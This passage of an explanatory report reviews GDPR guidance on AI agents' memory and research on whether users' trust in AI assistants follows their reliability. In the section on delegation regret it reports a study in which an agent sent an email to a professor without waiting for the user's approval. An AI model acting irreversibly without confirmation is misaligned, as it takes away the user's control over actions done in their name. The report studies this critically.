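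Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addressed agents' memory in a 71-page document in February 2026. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* explains that the document is guidance, not an enforcement ruling. The authority wants companies to separate memory by user and by purpose, limit how long they keep it, and design it to support access, correction and erasure, according to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*. It also expects them to be able to find personal data in prompts and other intermediate material, apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* reports. If companies followed that advice, a request about the user's back could cover the conversation and the summary as well as the saved entry. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the guidance also discusses the practical difficulty of answering such requests when an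 agent's memory is complex.

Organisations already struggle to erase data from simpler systems. In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how well erasure worked in practice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the regulators found problems with internal procedures for handling requests, and some organisations had inadequately anonymised data they should have deleted.

### Requiring an editable memory by law

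A right to request erasure is of little use to someone who doesn't know what an assistant has stored. Feng and colleagues propose regulating the interface so that users can inspect, change, delete and add to an agent's memory, including what the agent has inferred about them. They also want rules on how many clicks it takes to reach these controls, so that companies can't hide them in a settings menu. As a precedent, several countries require an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing email, and a regulator can check for an unsubscribe link by looking at the message.

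Checking a memory page is harder, because a company could provide a prominent page with a working delete button and still meet only part of the aim if the page shows a summary and the button removes one copy. Inspectors would have to plant facts, delete them and try to extract them again, much as Xie and colleagues did. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to develop tests of whether a required feature behaves as expected. They also advise checking any rule's effects on real users, since past rules about interfaces have sometimes backfired. If a rule makes memory pages easy to open, for example, a partner or colleague who picks up the user's phone can easily open them too.

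Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer. Several companies already provide memory pages because users like them, so by that standard the pages are not the most urgent target. Deleting every copy of a memory is a better candidate, since customers can't easily see whether this is happening.

Xu and colleagues propose regulating the step at which information enters memory, partly because companies redesign their settings so often. A company would have to disclose its default rule for what it remembers, give users a lasting way to change that rule, and announce any significant change to it. Each remembered item would keep a link to its source. The same rule would apply to a remark typed into a chat and to one the assistant found in an email to a hotel.

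## Whether users' trust follows the assistant's reliability

Users can't check every booking, message and memory, so they have to take some of the assistant's work on trust. A traveller whose last ten trips went smoothly may stop opening the log. Whether that is wise depends on how often the assistant is right and whether the traveller would notice a mistake.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

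Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the assistant will serve the user's goals when the user stands to lose something if it doesn't. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a new itinerary without reading it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) treats the two as related but distinct, because people who say they trust a system may still make the final decision themselves, for instance if they are accountable for it.

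Lee and See (2004), cited in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), describe trust in automation as depending on a system's perceived performance, process and purpose. For a travel assistant, performance is whether it arranged past trips correctly. Process is how it works, for example whether it reads the calendar before changing anything. Purpose is what its developers built it to do, and a traveller might worry that it favours hotels that pay commission. An action log provides good evidence about process and some about performance, but little about purpose.

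According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation considers trust appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every assistant is right about the reliable ones only by luck. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the main goal in this research is appropriate reliance, which means that people accept a system's work when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But many studies measure trust with a general questionnaire, which can't show whether people do this.

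Suppose an assistant completes 100 tasks, 80 of them correctly, and users review the results with one of two interfaces. The numbers are invented.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong results accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| All results accepted | 84 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 81 |
| Share of errors accepted | 60% | 85% |

A correct decision means accepting a right result or rejecting a wrong one, so users make 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions with A and 78 + 3 = 81 with B. The company that makes B could truthfully report that acceptance rose from 84 to 95 and that decisions improved slightly. But a user who accepted all 100 results unread would also make 80 correct decisions. Comparing how often users accept right and wrong results is more informative. With A, users accept 90% of right results and 60% of wrong ones, a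 gap of 30 percentage points. With B, the gap is only 12.5 points, so B's users are much worse at telling right results from wrong ones.

Which interface is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. If rejecting a right result does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does k units, the total harm is 8 + 12k with A and 2 + 17k with B, so B is better only if k is below 1.2. Redoing a correct hotel booking takes a few minutes, while an unnoticed error can mean arriving on the wrong day, so A would be better for most travel.

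### Trusting good and bad plans alike

He and colleagues tested whether taking part in an assistant's work improves people's judgement of it. They had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and paying off a credit card. One group let the assistant plan and act alone. Another could edit its plans, a third could correct its actions as it worked, and a fourth could do both.

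For each task, participants said yes or no when asked if they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later if they trusted the execution. They scored a point for trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one. This measure of "calibrated trust" is the share of correct decisions, as in the example above, and has the same weakness, because participants who trust everything can score well.

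Three of the assistant's six plans had flaws, so a person who trusted every plan would have scored 0.50. Every group averaged 0.50 or 0.51. The scores for individual tasks show that people who let the assistant work alone trusted 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones. For people who could correct actions but not plans, the figures were 87% and 89%.

This result is worse than it looks because the flawed plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest. Even simply distrusting software with money would have raised the scores. In one of these tasks, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step and the assistant carried out only one. Everyone in the fully automatic group got a wrong result on this task, and about half of them trusted it.

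People judged finished work somewhat more accurately than plans. The fully automatic group scored 0.66 on execution, where trusting every result would have scored 0.54. Taking part didn't raise this score or significantly change trust as measured by a questionnaire. Participants who edited plans made some of the good ones worse.

He et al. suspect that the plans were too plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." People who generally trust automation reported much more trust in this assistant (a correlation of 0.70) but were slightly worse at judging its results (−0.17).

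The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes on these tasks. People who always trusted the assistant would then be right more often, which would raise their scores without making them better at spotting the remaining errors.

Older research is more encouraging. Pochampally and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which a system's features, including its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the person or the setting did. Trust can therefore follow reliability, at least when people can see how reliable a system is. That is hard to see when a neatly numbered plan omits a transaction.

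### Competent work that nobody authorised

People's ratings of their trust in an agent depend only partly on its accuracy. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. The students rated their trust after each task on a five-point scale. Average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. For writing and sending an email to a professor, it fell to 3.10, and the students' wish for the agent to ask first rose to 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the other tasks.

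All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. One had explicitly told it to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to wait for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without approval.

The researchers argue that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone don't reduce trust. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only recommended a file and left the submission to the student. This explanation is plausible, but the students also rated the email task as the least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect poorer work.

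If people distrust an assistant because it makes mistakes, a company should make it more accurate or its errors easier to find, but greater accuracy won't help if they distrust it because it acts without permission. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a test that separates these two causes. Participants read week-long logs in which the agent sometimes acts where the user wanted to approve first, or keeps asking where the user had delegated the job. They rate their trust at days 2, 4 and 7. Every outcome in the logs is correct, so mistakes can't explain any change in trust.

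### Two interfaces that moved trust in opposite directions

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) built *MUSE*, an interface for agents that analyse data. It summarises the agent's steps at five levels of detail, flags suspicious ones, and offers ways to check or repair them on the spot. Fifteen people each did two tasks. Five used MUSE, five used the agent's raw logs, and five used DiLLS, a rival interface with layered summaries and the same kind of warnings but no repair tools.

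People using MUSE were the most confident in their results and agreed most strongly that the system helped them trust its outputs. They succeeded in nine of ten tasks, compared with five of ten for people using raw logs. But people using DiLLS also succeeded in nine of ten, so MUSE's users reported more trust than DiLLS's users without succeeding more often. MUSE's users resolved more warnings, 2.8 on average compared with 0.8, which may have improved their work in ways the pass-or-fail measure missed. With five people per interface, the study could not reliably detect small differences in success.

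Participants in the study worked with a weaker model on one task and a stronger one on the other, without knowing which was which. The weaker model triggered 27% more warnings, but Chen and colleagues found no evidence that people could reliably tell the two apart.

In an experiment reported in *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written text about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with a more detailed interface. This interface split each answer into claims, matched them to evidence in the papers, and marked any that had no support. Participants trusted the AI significantly less with the detailed interface, but their confidence in the result and the amount they changed the text did not differ significantly.

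Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the participants became more cautious but still relied on the AI's text to avoid a demanding task. This is somewhat uncertain because they measured reliance by how many characters a person would have to change to turn the AI's text into the edited version. That measure doesn't distinguish correcting a false claim from rewording a true one, so participants might have edited the same amount but focused more on the text that needed correcting.

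### Does transparency build trust, and should it?

People who build these systems often assume that users' trust follows reliability. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who both build and use systems in which several AI agents share a task. One called transparency "paramount to creating trust", but expected that a user's first demand would be "prove it". That person also described the catch-22 of the title: a business needs transparency before it can depend on a system for long, but it won't ask for transparency until someone convinces it that the system works.

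Others wanted products to state plainly what they can't do. One had tried having models include a confidence estimate with each reply, so that users could judge how far to trust it. That helps only if the estimates are accurate, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' own estimates are often poor enough to mislead users. It suggests testing whether reliability figures measured from an agent's past performance work better.

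These interviews are useful evidence of what builders believe, but they didn't measure anyone's trust. The experiments measured different things:

| Study and comparison | Stated trust | Acceptance or reliance | Errors found or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: taking part or leaving the assistant alone | No significant change | No better at separating good work from bad | Some flawed plans repaired, some good ones damaged |
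| Chen and colleagues: MUSE or DiLLS | Higher | Not measured | More warnings resolved |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues: evidence for each claim or citations | Lower | Same amount of editing | Not measured |
| Pochampally and colleagues: sending an email or other tasks | Lower for the email | Not measured | Not measured |

Transparency can raise or lower users' trust. Trust rose with an interface that helped people repair problems and fell with one that mainly exposed them. It can also rise for bad reasons. In the Magentic-UI experiment, a new interface made people more confident when they missed errors but didn't help them catch more. In Yan's study, people felt as much in control under the rules that blocked the least overreach as under the others.

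A good display should raise trust in right results and lower it in wrong ones, so transparency shouldn't always increase trust. If an assistant is less reliable than its users think, their average trust should fall once they can see its work. The drop in trust in the PaperTrail experiment may therefore mean that the display worked, but an average trust score isn't enough to tell. Researchers would need to vary how reliable the system is and check whether people's reliance changes with it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes this as the typical test of appropriate trust.

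### Would experience correct it?

Users can learn only from the errors they notice, so even months of use might not teach them how reliable an assistant really is. In the invented example, the assistant is right 80% of the time, but after 100 tasks it would seem to be right 95% of the time with interface B and 84% with interface A. Some errors come to light later, as when a friend asks why the dinner was cancelled, but a remark quietly passed to an employer might never do so.

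Experiments that last for weeks and use people's own accounts could measure how closely users' trust follows an assistant's reliability, but they are scarce. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls for studies of whether trust converges on an agent's true reliability. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) also calls for long-term studies. Some of its participants said they checked a model's output completely but also described accepting its summaries uncritically, which is a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

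The best long-term data on agents come from Claude Code, where experienced users let far more sessions run without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as likely causes. The trend therefore can't show whether users' trust came to match the assistant's reliability more closely.

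Anthropic also sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. This is strong evidence of ability, but about half of the attempts at such tasks would fail, and the user would still have to find out which ones.

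### The case for trust in its own right

Stated trust arguably matters even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. Appropriate reliance is defined only for work the assistant has already done, but the user must first decide whether to hand over the task at all. Someone who distrusts the assistant may never connect their mail account, in which case they will accept no errors but also get none of the benefit. The table of 100 results doesn't include this kind of under-reliance. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study were hesitant to use OpenClaw with their real accounts (3.85 out of 5), and nine of the 20 would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

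People often use AI heavily without trusting it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Many kept using chatbots after serious errors because they felt that AI let them do more with their lives. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A business owner had no thought of giving up her chatbot even though, ten hours before an investor meeting, it failed to deliver the presentation it had promised.

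The study recruited daily users, so it missed people who had quit out of distrust. Its participants also used chatbots, whose mistakes users can often ignore, whereas an agent's mistake may already have reached a professor. The study still shows that trust isn't always necessary for use, but distrust could be a much bigger obstacle to using agents.

If so, it is better to address the cause of the obstacle than to try to raise trust directly. None of the 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' study refused to use the tool again, and they largely agreed that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5). Fifteen asked for better previews before the agent acts. Shome and colleagues also found that commercial agents relied on users' trust without first establishing that they were credible. A company can win trust with a reassuring interface whether or not the assistant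 deserves it, but a student who sees an email before it goes out can judge it and decide whether the assistant should send it.
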